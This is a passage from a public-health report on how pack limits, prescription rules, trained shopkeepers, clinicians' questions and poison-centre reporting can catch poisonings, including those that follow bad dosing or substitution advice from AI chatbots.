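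Such a rule also affects everyone with a good reason to buy. Checks that rely on a seller's judgement inconvenience ordinary customers less, but they work only if the seller notices a problem.

### The UK's limits on pack size

In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, because more and more people were dying or needing liver transplants after overdoses. Many hospital patients who had overdosed told researchers that they acted on impulse and used medicine they already had. Smaller packs leave less medicine in the house and limit how much someone in a crisis can buy at once. The crisis may pass before that person reaches another shop.

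Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, evaluated the limits with an interrupted time series. They fitted a trend to quarterly deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales between 1993 and September 1998, extended it to 2009, and compared it with the actual number of deaths. Counting suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, there were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the trend predicted, or 765 fewer over 11 years, a fall of 43%. Including accidental deaths, there were 990 fewer. They estimated a fall of 36% when they assumed that deaths would have stayed level without the limits instead of continuing to rise.

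Deaths from other drugs also fell, by 25%, but without the sudden drop seen in paracetamol deaths after the law changed, and adjusting for them made little difference to the paracetamol result. The sudden drop disappears if the researchers split the series at January 1998, when manufacturers began changing their packs, though a downward trend remains. The new packs reached shops gradually, so a sudden drop in January would have been surprising anyway, but the timing is still weaker evidence than it first appears.

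The limits seem to have made overdoses less dangerous without making them rarer. Non-fatal paracetamol overdoses at an Oxford hospital averaged 567 a year before the change and 602 a year afterwards. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by 61%, but this fall was not significant under the more cautious assumption, and neither was the fall in transplants. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a study of Scottish hospital data, has since cited the 61% as the reduction in both deaths and transplants, rather than in registrations.

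### The dispute over what caused the fall

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, also found a sudden drop in deaths, of 2.69 per million people a year, from a peak rate of 8.8 per million in 1997. But they doubt that the limits on pack sizes caused it, because deaths involving antidepressants, which people can get only on prescription, fell in a similar way. Something else may have been reducing drug deaths in general.

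Their other comparisons give this doubt less support. Aspirin deaths fell similarly, but the same law had also reduced aspirin pack sizes. Deaths from combination products containing paracetamol fell less at the time of the change, and suicides that didn't involve drugs did not fall. The argument therefore depends mainly on the comparison with antidepressants. With only 12 yearly figures, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference, although Morgan and colleagues believe it was sensitive enough. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, point out that average deaths fell from 212 a year to 154, and say readers could be forgiven for finding the conclusion puzzling. Gunnell also co-wrote the later, favourable evaluation. That evaluation still has the better data, with 68 quarterly figures and an adjustment for deaths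 from all other drugs.

Evidence from neighbouring countries is less favourable. Scotland had the same limits, but researchers found no effect on deaths there. Cutting pack size further also doesn't automatically make overdoses smaller. Ireland introduced stricter limits in 2001, with 24 tablets per pack in pharmacies, 12 elsewhere and one pack per sale. Gunnell and colleagues compared 4,858 overdoses at six English hospitals with 3,509 in Ireland and found that the Irish overdoses were about as large, because people there used more packs. Irish households may have had more packs, or shops there may have been less strict about selling one at a time.

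*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes the evidence on deaths as mixed in the first years and more favourable in later studies. It also rates four of the five reviews on medicines as critically low in quality. The UK limits probably prevented deaths, but nobody can say how much of the 43% was due to them.

### Which purchases a pack limit reaches

*Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) describes 127 consecutive patients at an Oxford hospital whom clinicians asked in 2022 where their paracetamol had come from. In 77% of cases it was already at home, 17% of patients had bought it for the overdose, and 6% had used both sources. A shop assistant watching for signs of distress could therefore have met at most 23% of these patients as they bought paracetamol for the overdose. A pack limit also applies to the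 ordinary purchases people keep at home, made perhaps months earlier, when even an attentive assistant would have seen nothing wrong.

The limit works less well against people who plan an overdose. The patients who had bought paracetamol for the overdose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent than those who used what was at home (11.2 against 6.8), and their overdoses were about twice as large. Gunnell and colleagues interviewed 60 patients who had taken larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about the overdose, but ten had tried to buy more than the limit at once, and four had succeeded. Nine said they knew about the limit and had spread their purchases to get round it. These interviews understate the limit's effect, since anyone it stopped completely would not have been in hospital to take part.

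How regulators write such a rule affects how easily shops can break it. The 1998 law governs what manufacturers put in a pack, so shops would struggle to find larger packs to sell. The stricter limit on the number of packs per customer was voluntary, and it works only if someone at the till applies it. After the researchers reported one large online sale to the UK regulator, the pharmacy introduced a cap.

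### Newer changes to paracetamol sales

On 1 February 2025, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration reduced the largest paracetamol pack that supermarkets can sell from 20 tablets to 16, and the largest that pharmacies can sell without a pharmacist's supervision from 100 to 50. Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, consider the change too recent to evaluate fully. Their figures cover 24,092 hospital admissions in New South Wales and end in September 2020, so they can serve as a baseline.

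In June 2020, Australia had already begun requiring customers to get a pharmacist's help to buy one form of paracetamol. InSight+, an Australian medical news site, reports that a study of this change did not show a reduction in poisonings. One possible reason, based on the German pharmacy visits, is that a pharmacist who is present may still not ask any questions.

Chidiac and colleagues also cite evidence from Denmark and South Korea. After Denmark stopped sales of paracetamol and similar painkillers to people under 18, poisoning admissions in that age group fell by 17%. In 2012, South Korea began allowing convenience stores and supermarkets to sell paracetamol, and intentional poisonings among adolescents rose. Both results are consistent with those from the UK, though neither proves that the rule change was responsible.

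### Codeine in Australia

A regulator can also make a medicine prescription-only, so that a prescriber has to agree before a pharmacy can sell it. Australia did this in February 2018 with low-dose codeine, an opioid that pharmacies had sold over the counter, often in tablets that also contained paracetamol or ibuprofen. According to *Impact of Removing Nonprescription Codeine in Australia*, prolonged misuse of the tablets with ibuprofen could lead to dependence, stomach bleeding and kidney failure, and there was little evidence that such a low dose of codeine improved pain relief. A pharmacist would have found this harm hard to notice in a single sale, because each purchase was normal and the danger came from repeated purchases over months.

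*Over-the-Counter Drug Misuse and Dependence*, a review of the ethics of such rules, reports that calls to poison centres fell by 50.8% after the change and hospital admissions by 53%, with no increase in the use of other drugs that cause dependence. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they may include a decline that had already begun. Still, both falls are much larger than the 25% fall in other drug deaths over 11 years that complicates the UK results.

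Some people who had bought codeine from a pharmacist went to a doctor for it instead. Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids*, analysed records from 464 general practices in the state of Victoria. In the month after codeine became prescription-only, doctors prescribed it to an additional 76 people in every 10,000. The rule was meant to have doctors make this decision, so the increase alone doesn't show that it failed, but how well it protects each patient depends on how well the doctor checks. These patients also had to make an appointment for something they used to buy in minutes.

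Others may have switched to plain painkillers. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* notes that sales data suggested people were buying more paracetamol and ibuprofen. But the regular codeine users in that study were taking significantly lower doses of both 12 months after the change than before. Both findings can be true because sales figures include occasional users who replaced a combination tablet with a plain one, while many regular users had been taking paracetamol or ibuprofen with every dose of codeine and would have taken less of these painkillers once they cut down on codeine.

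Australia's result may have been better than most. The same study cites a global review which found that people often used more of other substances after a medicine became harder to get. It also cites a review of tighter US rules on another opioid, which found that prescribing of other opioids rose. Anyone evaluating such a rule should therefore count poisonings from all drugs, not only the restricted one.

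### When pharmacies ignore the rule

A prescription-only rule depends on pharmacies refusing to sell without a prescription. For *Non-prescribed sale of antibiotics for acute childhood diarrhea*, Erku and Aberra (2018) sent simulated patients to 50 pharmacies and drug stores in the Ethiopian town of Gondar, where the law forbids selling antibiotics without a prescription. Staff sold a medicine in 46 of the 50 visits about a cold or similar infection, and every medicine listed for these visits is an antibiotic. Staff made sales in 86 of the 100 visits overall, but this figure is harder to interpret because the medicines for a child's diarrhoea included rehydration salts, which are not antibiotics. Staff asked about drug allergies in only seven of the 86 sales.

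The problem also occurs in large cities. Do, Quan and colleagues (2025) sent a simulated patient with cold symptoms to 352 pharmacies in Ho Chi Minh City, and 83% supplied antibiotics (*Antibiotic dispensing without a prescription across community pharmacies*). If each pharmacy independently has an 83% chance of supplying them, a customer who tries two has a 97% chance of getting them.

Staff in Gondar gave Erku and Aberra their reasons for selling antibiotics without a prescription. One said that customers are very confident about which antibiotic they want, that they have apparently used it before, and that over half of the pharmacy's profit comes from antibiotics. Another said that a refused customer would get the medicine from the neighbouring pharmacy without a question. Telling these sellers why the rule exists would probably change little. *Antibiotic Stewardship in Community Pharmacies*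 (Jamshed, Padzil and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 13 studies in which pharmacists generally understood that misuse makes antibiotics less effective, but most sold them without a prescription anyway.

A regulator has to make refusing a sale better for shops than selling, and do so for every shop in an area at once. Otherwise shops that obey the rules lose customers to those that don't. Inspectors could check compliance with simulated patients, as researchers do, but they would have to test more than one kind of request. *Factors associated with inappropriate antibiotic use in South African communities* reports that pharmacists there rarely sell antibiotics without a prescription for colds, but do so much more often for suspected sexually transmitted infections. In a survey, 22.8% of respondents had obtained antibiotics without a prescription, though some of these may have been left over from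 an earlier illness.

Inspectors would also need to record why a pharmacy refused a sale, because a refusal for lack of stock lasts only until the next delivery. The simulated patients in *Sales of antibiotics without a prescription in pharmacies, 2017 and 2021, China* noted whether staff asked for a prescription, thought antibiotics unnecessary or had none in stock.

### Shopkeepers without health training

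Many of the products a chatbot might suggest are sold by people who have never studied medicine. The closest evidence on what such sellers can do comes from pesticide shops in Sri Lanka, where pesticides are the most common means of self-harm in rural areas. In 14% to 20% of these poisonings, the person bought the pesticide to harm themselves.

Researchers first looked for signs that a shopkeeper could recognise by comparing people who had bought pesticides to harm themselves with a control group. *The role of alcohol use in pesticide suicide and self-harm* (Schölin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28% of the self-harm group were drunk when they bought the pesticide, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The self-harm group were also more likely to be under 30 and less likely to be farmers. In that group, 72% were drunk, not farmers, or both.

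Even when a sign is much more common among people at risk, most customers who show it may not be at risk. Suppose that one customer in 2,000 intends self-harm and that the controls are typical of everyone else. A shopkeeper who refused all drunk customers would then turn away about 36 others for each person at risk. Drunkenness would therefore be a poor reason to call the police but a reasonable one to refuse a sale, because a farmer who has been drinking can come back the next morning.

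Weerasinghe, Konradsen and colleagues (2018), in *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning*, used these signs to train 28 vendors from 14 shops. The two-hour session combined discussion, a lecture and role play. Vendors learned to look for drunkenness and unusual behaviour, and to ask questions that any farmer could answer, such as how old the crop was or what the pest had done to it. They could then ask a customer who worried them to come back later or bring a relative.

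In the three months before the training, three vendors refused four sales. In the three months after it, 15 of the 25 vendors still available refused to sell to 21 people. Some of the 21 were under age or unsure what they wanted, so not all were necessarily at risk. In one rural shop, the owner recognised that a 55-year-old mason who had been drinking did not want the product for farming. The owner talked with him at length and alerted his family.

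The vendors believed, from what they heard in their communities, that they had prevented at least seven attempts. They also learned that two people they had refused then bought pesticides from an untrained vendor, and one of them died. In at least two other cases, vendors in busy urban shops did not recognise the danger and made the sale. Rural vendors knew most of their customers, but urban vendors had to judge strangers while other customers waited.

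All of these results come from the vendors' own reports, and the pilot had no control group. Weerasinghe and colleagues present it as a test of whether training is feasible, and vendors did accept it, since 23 of 25 would recommend it to others. The pilot can't show whether fewer people were poisoned. Even if vendors spotted every buyer who showed a recognisable sign and persuaded them all not to go elsewhere, they would prevent only about 14% of the poisonings, assuming that 20% of cases involve a purchase for the purpose and 72% of those buyers show a sign.

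The same team designed a larger trial to measure the effect on poisonings directly. *Trial of Pesticide Vendor Training to Reduce Pesticide Self-poisoning in Rural Asia* (2019), its entry in Sri Lanka's clinical trials registry (SLCTR), describes 30 areas that receive the training one after another in random order, each serving as a control until then. The main outcome is hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning, which doesn't depend on what vendors remember. The trial was due to end in December 2022, but its entry, last modified in January of that year, still lists it as recruiting and gives no results, so for now the case for training shopkeepers rests on the pilot.

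### Locking up the product or removing it from sale

Another approach is to put the check in the buyer's home. Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, tested this in 180 groups of rural households in Sri Lanka, covering about 224,000 people. In half of the groups, chosen at random, they gave a lockable container to each household that farmed or kept pesticides. Over three years, there were 611 pesticide self-poisonings among people aged 14 or over in the groups with containers and 641 in the others. After adjustment, the rate was 7% lower with containers, but the result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase.

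After three years, 53% of households in the container groups were locking pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% of the others. The containers made no clear difference even in the first year, so declining use can't explain the result. A locked box works only if somebody locks it after every use and keeps the key from the person at risk, who may well be the farmer who owns the box. It also doesn't stop that person from buying more pesticide at a nearby shop. Several organisations, including the World Health Organization, had promoted secure storage after small pilots in which farmers liked it. That is a good reason to wait for trial results before promoting vendor training.

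Removing the most dangerous products needs no effort from households or shopkeepers. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 patients in hospital after deliberate self-poisoning. After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, the share of poisonings that involved pesticides fell by 18%, and the share of pesticide poisonings that were fatal fell by 67%. After bans on less toxic pesticides, self-poisonings did not fall and a larger share of them were fatal, probably because people switched to more dangerous substances. The regulator therefore has to consider what people will use instead of a banned product.

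### The impulsive buyer and the persuaded buyer

Most of this evidence concerns people in a crisis, where a delay of an hour can be enough for the crisis to pass. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that a product is safe is not in such a crisis, and may be sober, calm and just as convinced next week. They may think a shop that refuses the sale is being overcautious, and order the product elsewhere the same evening. In this respect they are more like the confident customers in Gondar than the impulsive patients in Oxford.

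But the persuaded buyer doesn't want to be harmed, and someone who believes a plan is healthy has good reason to change it on learning that it isn't. By contrast, 29 of Gunnell's 60 patients had noticed the overdose warning on the packet, and 23 of these said it hadn't affected their decision. The two groups can overlap, because a person in distress may also be following a chatbot's suggestions.

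| Rule or check | Someone in a crisis | Someone calmly following bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller packs | Less to hand, and time for the crisis to pass | Little effect on daily use, since the person can keep buying |
| Prescription-only sale, if enforced | Prevents an immediate purchase | Prevents the purchase until a prescriber agrees |
| Dangerous product banned or weakened | Less harm, if the substitute is safer | Less harm, if the substitute is safer |
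| Seller looks for drink or distress | Catches some people | Nothing to notice |
| Seller asks what the product is for | The person may lie | The person will probably tell the truth |
| Locked storage at home | No clear effect in a large trial | No effect, since the buyer has the key |

The right-hand column is mostly inferred from how each rule works, as these studies didn't record whether anyone had used AI. Accidental poisonings offer some evidence, because they also involve people who meant no harm. In Chidiac and colleagues' data, accidents made up 17% of paracetamol admissions but 43% of those with liver injury. These patients often reach hospital late because they don't realise they have taken too much. Common reasons for these overdoses include pain that the normal dose doesn't control and taking several products that contain paracetamol, both of which could easily happen to someone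 following a chatbot's plan.

Chidiac and colleagues cite Canadian research in which new labelling standards had no significant effect on admissions for accidental overdose. The strength of the tablets may matter more. *National Poison Center Calls Before vs After Availability of High-Dose Acetaminophen* (Martinez-De la Torre, Weiler and colleagues, 2020) analysed 15,790 calls in Switzerland and found that calls, particularly those about accidents, rose after the authorities approved a stronger tablet. A person who takes the usual number of stronger tablets out of habit gets more of the drug without noticing. A limit on strength prevents this mistake without anyone having to recognise it, so it should work equally well for someone following a chatbot's plan. The FDA's removal of bromide from nonprescription medicines had the same advantage, though it didn't cover the chemical that the man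 in the bromide case bought.

Prescription-only status should also work fairly well, because even a confident customer needs a prescription. It fails if the person finds a pharmacy that doesn't ask for one, and people who have already decided what they want are more likely to keep looking. Regulators should therefore test compliance with simulated patients who name the medicine, sound certain and mention that they can go elsewhere. In the Chinese study, simulated patients were told not to insist, so pharmacies may be less strict with a determined customer than the results suggest.

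Pack limits are the hardest to transfer because, like online quantity limits, they do little to stop someone taking small doses over months. More frequent purchases give staff more chances to notice, but only if the person returns to the same shop and someone there is paying attention.

Training shopkeepers could work for persuaded buyers if it taught them to ask what the product is for instead of looking for signs of distress. The Sri Lankan vendors asked about crops to expose people who were not farmers, but similar questions would also reveal an honest misunderstanding. A worker in a pool supply shop who asks "What are you using this for?" and hears that it will replace table salt needs no medical knowledge to see that something is wrong. The worker would need a clear instruction not to sell and a phone number to give the customer, such as a poison centre's.

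Any of these rules may also lead a buyer persuaded by AI advice to ask the chatbot for a substitute. Sri Lanka's experience with less toxic pesticides suggests that the substitute can be worse than the original. Before banning a product because of bad AI advice, a regulator could ask the main chatbots for alternatives and check whether these are safer and still on sale.

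## Checking by doctors, emergency departments and poison centres

A doctor can ask about a patient's plans, look up their medical history, order blood tests and offer another treatment. No other layer can do all of this, but on most routes people reach a doctor only by chance or once they are ill.

Clinicians can stop a harmful plan before anyone acts on it, but only if the person sees them beforehand and the plan comes up. They can also recognise and limit harm that has already started, which requires working out what the person took. Catch rates should be estimated separately for these two tasks.

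### Who sees a clinician after asking AI

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or another provider. For mental health, the figure was 42%. Young adults were less likely to follow up on physical health. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so about 42% of the users in this age group followed up.

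The 58% is a poor estimate of how often a doctor checks a harmful plan before someone acts on it. Nearly all of these users had looked up symptoms or general information, and many probably had no plan for a doctor to stop. Others may have seen a doctor only after acting on the advice. People whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured also have less reason to book an appointment, so those who most need the check are probably less likely to get it.

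Chatbots also influence who reaches a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025 and estimates that about 14 million people have skipped a visit after using AI. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Saudi survey, 22.3% of participants had postponed a visit because AI reassured them, but 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. Some of the postponed visits were surely unnecessary, but the survey can't distinguish these from the dangerous delays.

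### How many tell the clinician

Researchers have begun to measure how often people tell a doctor about AI advice. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed adults in Poland in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, and McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed young people in the US in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. Two US companies that sell services to medical practices, Phreesia and the booking site Zocdoc, have also published figures. Zocdoc's results appear in Pennic's *Zocdoc Report* (2026).

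| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wójcik and colleagues (Poland) | 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit | 82.5% answered "no" when asked if they had told a doctor |
| *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives* (Saudi Arabia) | 383 participants | 66.3% had not told their clinician |
| McBain and colleagues (US) | People aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 63.3% had told nobody, and 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult |
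| Phreesia (US) | Patients who use AI for health | 48% don't tell their doctor what the chatbot said |
| Pennic (US) | Patients in Zocdoc's survey of 1,186 adults | 23% had hidden their AI use from a doctor, and another 24% would |

Zocdoc's figure is the lowest partly because it counts only patients who deliberately hid their chatbot use. It leaves out patients who never thought to mention it, whose doctors are just as uninformed.

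The Polish figure, 82.5%, is the highest and the hardest to interpret. Wójcik and colleagues recruited mainly through Instagram, and 84.3% of their respondents used AI for health, compared with about a third of US adults. They also didn't confirm that the medical visit took place, so some people who answered "no" may never have seen a doctor. They warn against treating the figure as the share of patients who withhold this information at appointments. Still, the surveys together suggest that a doctor who waits for patients to bring up AI advice will miss about half of it or more.

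Talking to a doctor about a problem may not make people much more likely to disclose that they also asked a chatbot about it. In McBain and colleagues' survey, young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot about it. Among chatbot users, those who had spoken to a physician were no more likely to have told anyone about the chatbot (odds ratio 1.01), but the analysis included only 184 users, so their true odds could be less than half or more than double those of other users.

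Many patients seem to fear the doctor's reaction. Among the 235 people in Wójcik and colleagues' study who had answered "no" and had not skipped a visit because of AI, 86.4% feared a negative reaction and 74.9% didn't want to undermine the doctor's authority. According to Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, nearly four in five clinicians want patients to tell them. However, Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports that 14% of patients aged 65 or over said their clinician had played down or dismissed the AI information.

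Clinicians may not realise how often they fail to notice that a patient has used AI. HIT Consultant reports that 72% of the clinicians in Zocdoc's survey said they could tell when a patient had used it, but a doctor who fails to notice will rarely find out. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, 60% of doctors and nurses said patients frequently bring in AI-generated information. This could be true even if most patients who use AI don't mention it. If a doctor sees 100 patients a week, 30 of them have asked a chatbot and only a third of those say so, the doctor still hears about it ten times a week, which feels frequent.

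If 58% of people who ask AI about their physical health later see a clinician, and 34% of these mention the AI advice, as in the Saudi survey, then a clinician hears about it in about 20% of cases. This rough estimate combines figures from two countries, and a doctor can also discover a harmful plan without learning where it came from. Telling a clinician about the advice doesn't guarantee a useful conversation. In the Saudi survey, 17.8% of participants, more than half of those who had mentioned their AI use, said their clinician made no comment on it.

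### Asking about AI advice

epocrates' *Millions of Americans now turn to AI for health advice* (2026) advises clinicians to ask patients whether they have used AI, and to be ready to correct what it told them. A direct question may also make it easier for patients who fear a negative reaction to speak up. Time is the main obstacle, as 63% of the clinicians in Zocdoc's survey said that correcting AI misinformation makes appointments longer.

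A clinician could start by making it easy to say yes: "A lot of people ask ChatGPT or something similar before they come in. Did you?" If so, four questions cover most of what the clinician needs:

1. "What did you ask it, and what did you tell it about your health?"
2. "What did it suggest, including how much to take and for how long?"
3. "Have you bought or started anything since then, even a food or something that isn't a medicine?"
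4. "Have you stopped, cut down or put off anything, such as a tablet, a test or an appointment?"

The first two questions are much the same as those for the pharmacy counter. If someone with kidney disease asked a chatbot about painkillers without mentioning their kidneys, the doctor can explain what was missing without arguing about whether chatbots are any good. For the second question, the chat is more reliable than the patient's memory, because a dose is easy to misremember.

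The question about purchases has to be broad because people don't always count what they take as a medicine. The man in the bromide case told his doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. The last question covers cases where the patient buys nothing, such as Wan's taper of her epilepsy drug. A doctor who looks only at the prescription list will see the prescribed dose, which may not be the dose the patient is taking.

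If there is time for only one question, the doctor should ask, "Have you started, stopped or changed anything since we last met, or are you thinking about it?" This covers bad advice from any source, and the last part gives the doctor a chance to hear about a plan before the patient acts on it. Patients who fear judgement may still not mention the chatbot, but the doctor can stop most harmful plans without knowing where they came from.

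The clinician then has to persuade the patient to change their plan. Someone who wanted to eat less salt still wants to after learning that the substitute is poisonous, so suggesting a safe way to do it will probably work better than lecturing them about AI. A patient who is lectured may not tell the clinician about their next plan.

### Identifying an unusual poisoning

Emergency staff often have to start treatment before they know the cause. They support the patient's breathing and circulation while they find out what the patient took, how much and when. They ask the patient, relatives and ambulance crew, and look for packets. Physical signs can also narrow down the cause. For example, slow breathing with very small pupils suggests an opioid.

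Laboratories don't test for every possible poison. Most hospitals can measure paracetamol quickly, but for an unusual chemical a doctor usually has to suspect it first, request a specific test and wait for a specialist laboratory. The first clue may therefore be an odd result in a routine test. One that doctors calculate from routine results is the anion gap:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate

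With typical values of 140, 104 and 24 millimoles per litre, the gap is 12. If bromide in the blood falsely raises the chloride reading to 126, the gap becomes 140 − 126 − 24 = −10. The gap is normally positive because blood contains more unmeasured negative particles than unmeasured positive ones. A clearly negative gap suggests that a test result is wrong or that the blood contains something unusual, which gives doctors a reason to ask about substances they hadn't considered.

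Doctors can also phone a poison centre about a suspected poisoning. Its specialists look up the product's ingredients and advise on which symptoms to expect, which tests to run, whether there is an antidote and how long to observe the patient. They can also work backwards from symptoms to possible causes, but the list is much shorter if the caller can name a product. In many countries the public can call too, so a poison centre could stop a plan before anyone swallows anything, but a person who trusts a chatbot's plan has little reason to call.

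Staff most urgently need the name of the product. If the patient brings the container, it hardly matters for treatment whether a chatbot or a neighbour recommended the product. The source of the advice matters more when the patient doesn't connect the product with the illness, because the chat may contain the product's name, the dose and the start date, and it explains why the patient took it. Without the chat, doctors have good reason to investigate more common causes first, such as an infection, a psychiatric illness or a medicine on the patient's record. That takes time, as it did in the bromide case. When a patient is too confused to answer, staff can ask relatives whether anything new has arrived by post or appeared in the kitchen.

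For paracetamol, the usual problem is working out the dose. The antidote, acetylcysteine, works best if treatment starts within about eight hours of an overdose, when many people still feel well. After a single overdose, doctors can use a standard chart to interpret the blood level according to the time since the person took the drug. The chart doesn't work for someone who has taken somewhat too much every day for a week, as a person following a bad dosing plan might. Their blood level may look harmless even though the liver is already injured, so doctors have to rely on liver tests and the patient's account. A patient who followed a chatbot's instructions may sincerely report taking "the normal dose". Staff should ask how many tablets the patient took, how strong they were and at what times.

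### The French warning

France's medicines agency, the ANSM, warned on 26 November 2026 that AI advice about medicines can be dangerous (*Médicaments et traitements*). According to *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle* (Chauvin, 2026), the agency knew of at least eight reports of medication errors and adverse effects linked to chatbots between 2024 and 2026. One person needed hospital treatment. The people involved were aged 17 to 89, and nearly half were 18 or younger.

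Dosing errors were prominent among the reports. They included paracetamol overdoses and a case in which a pregnant woman took too much of a migraine medicine on a chatbot's recommendation. In another case, someone received the wrong product because of an error in an automatic translation of a prescription. Loupia (2026), in *L'ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l'IA pour doser les médicaments*, describes all eight reports as adverse effects in patients who had followed AI advice, but the translation case doesn't really fit. "Medication incidents", the term in What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026), is more accurate. The difference matters for prevention because a pharmacist could have caught the translation error by checking the original prescription, but may have no chance to prevent an overdose of paracetamol tablets already at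 home.

The ANSM tells people to check a chatbot's answer against the medicine's leaflet or with a health professional. The leaflet gives the maximum dose, so reading it should be enough to catch an obvious overdose, if the person doubts the chatbot enough to look.

Staff at French regional drug-safety centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne had already raised the problem in a medical journal in August, in *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026). Regional centres also pass cases to the ANSM, so the paper and the warning may concern some of the same patients. Anyone totalling the cases should first check for overlap.

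### Why eight reports can't give a frequency

Eight reports in nearly three years is very few for a system whose regional centres recorded 58,934 cases of adverse effects in 2025 alone (ANSM, *Rapport d'activité 2025*, 2026). Jonniaux notes in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA* (2026) that the true number could be much higher.

A case is likely to be counted only if the harmed person sees a professional and mentions the chatbot, and the professional reports the case. Suppose 80% of harmed people see a professional, 50% of these mention the chatbot, and professionals report 20% of the cases they hear about. The system would record 8% of cases (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2), so eight reports would mean 100 people harmed. If the shares were 40%, 10% and 2%, it would record 0.08% of cases, and eight reports would mean 10,000 people harmed. These shares are invented, but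 it is impossible to tell from the reports alone which set is closer to the truth.

Calculating a frequency also requires the number of people at risk, which here means people in France who acted on AI advice about a medicine. Chauvin cites an OpenAI figure of more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health, but that figure covers every kind of health question.

Some reports may also blame the wrong cause. French doctors should report an adverse effect as soon as they suspect a link with a medicine, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Ce que disent l'ANSM et la loi aux médecins*. This is a sensible way to spot new dangers early, but it means a report is only a suspicion. Even when the medicine clearly caused the harm, the person might have misread a chatbot's correct answer, or might have taken the same dose even without asking it.

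Trends in the reports will also be hard to interpret, because after the November warning more professionals will probably ask about AI and mention it when they report a case. If the ANSM receives 30 reports next year, that won't show that chatbots have become more dangerous.

Some harms may also have no reporting route. The French reporting duty covers suspected adverse effects of medicines and certain related products, so a doctor might not think to report a poisoning with a pool chemical, or a blood clot that went untreated because a chatbot's answer reassured the patient. Poison centres take calls about all kinds of substances and would be better placed to record the poisoning, but they have no obvious reason to hear about the clot.

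### Turning a report into a correction

Reports are much more useful for finding mistakes to fix than for estimating how often harm occurs. The French centres reported 79 notable medication errors to the ANSM in 2025, and in 73 of these cases someone took at least one step to reduce the risk. These figures cover medication errors of all kinds, not just AI-related ones, but they show that a regulator can act before it has a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs.

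To investigate a report that "an AI recommended too much paracetamol", a developer needs the product's name and version, the date, the user's exact words, the full answer and any medical history the model had. It could then ask its current models the question many times, with different wording, to see whether the mistake still occurs. If it does, the developer can correct it and add the question to the tests it runs before each release. The doctors in the bromide case had no chat log to send, so clinicians should ask early whether the patient is willing to save or share the conversation.

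Sellers need different details: the product, the listing, the strength, the quantity and what the buyer meant to do with it. A seller who learned that somebody had eaten a pool chemical could add a specific warning or ask buyers how they intend to use it. Neither the seller nor the developer needs the patient's name, so a medicines agency or poison centre could remove it, combine similar reports and pass on the relevant details. It should also ask what the company changed in response.

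It is unclear whether any country's reporting form has a separate field for AI advice. The eight French cases show that this information can reach an agency. But if reporters can mention it only in a written description, the agency has to search for words such as "ChatGPT" and will miss reports that say only that the patient "looked it up online". A separate field could offer "yes", "no" and "not asked", with space for the chatbot's name. Without "not asked", anyone analysing the forms could mistake a blank for "no".

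### When the clinician's own AI tool is wrong

Clinicians also use AI to check medical questions. The maker of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for this purpose, claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Bergsbaken and colleagues at the school found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that didn't apply. These examples don't show how often the tool is wrong, but both kinds of mistake could make a clinician's check fail.

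Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a heart medicine, and the patient asks a doctor whether this is right. The doctor isn't sure and asks an AI tool. If the tool makes the same mistake, the doctor may approve the dose with more confidence because two sources agree. Their agreement would mean little if both systems had drawn on the same articles or were built on similar models. The doctor can also introduce the error into the tool. If the patient reports a chatbot's wrong diagnosis and the doctor enters it as a fact, the tool's answer will be about the wrong illness.

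Research that doesn't apply to the patient may be harder to notice than a wrong dose, because the paper is real and its findings may be correct. The doctor has to open the paper and check that the patients in it were similar and had the same condition and treatment.

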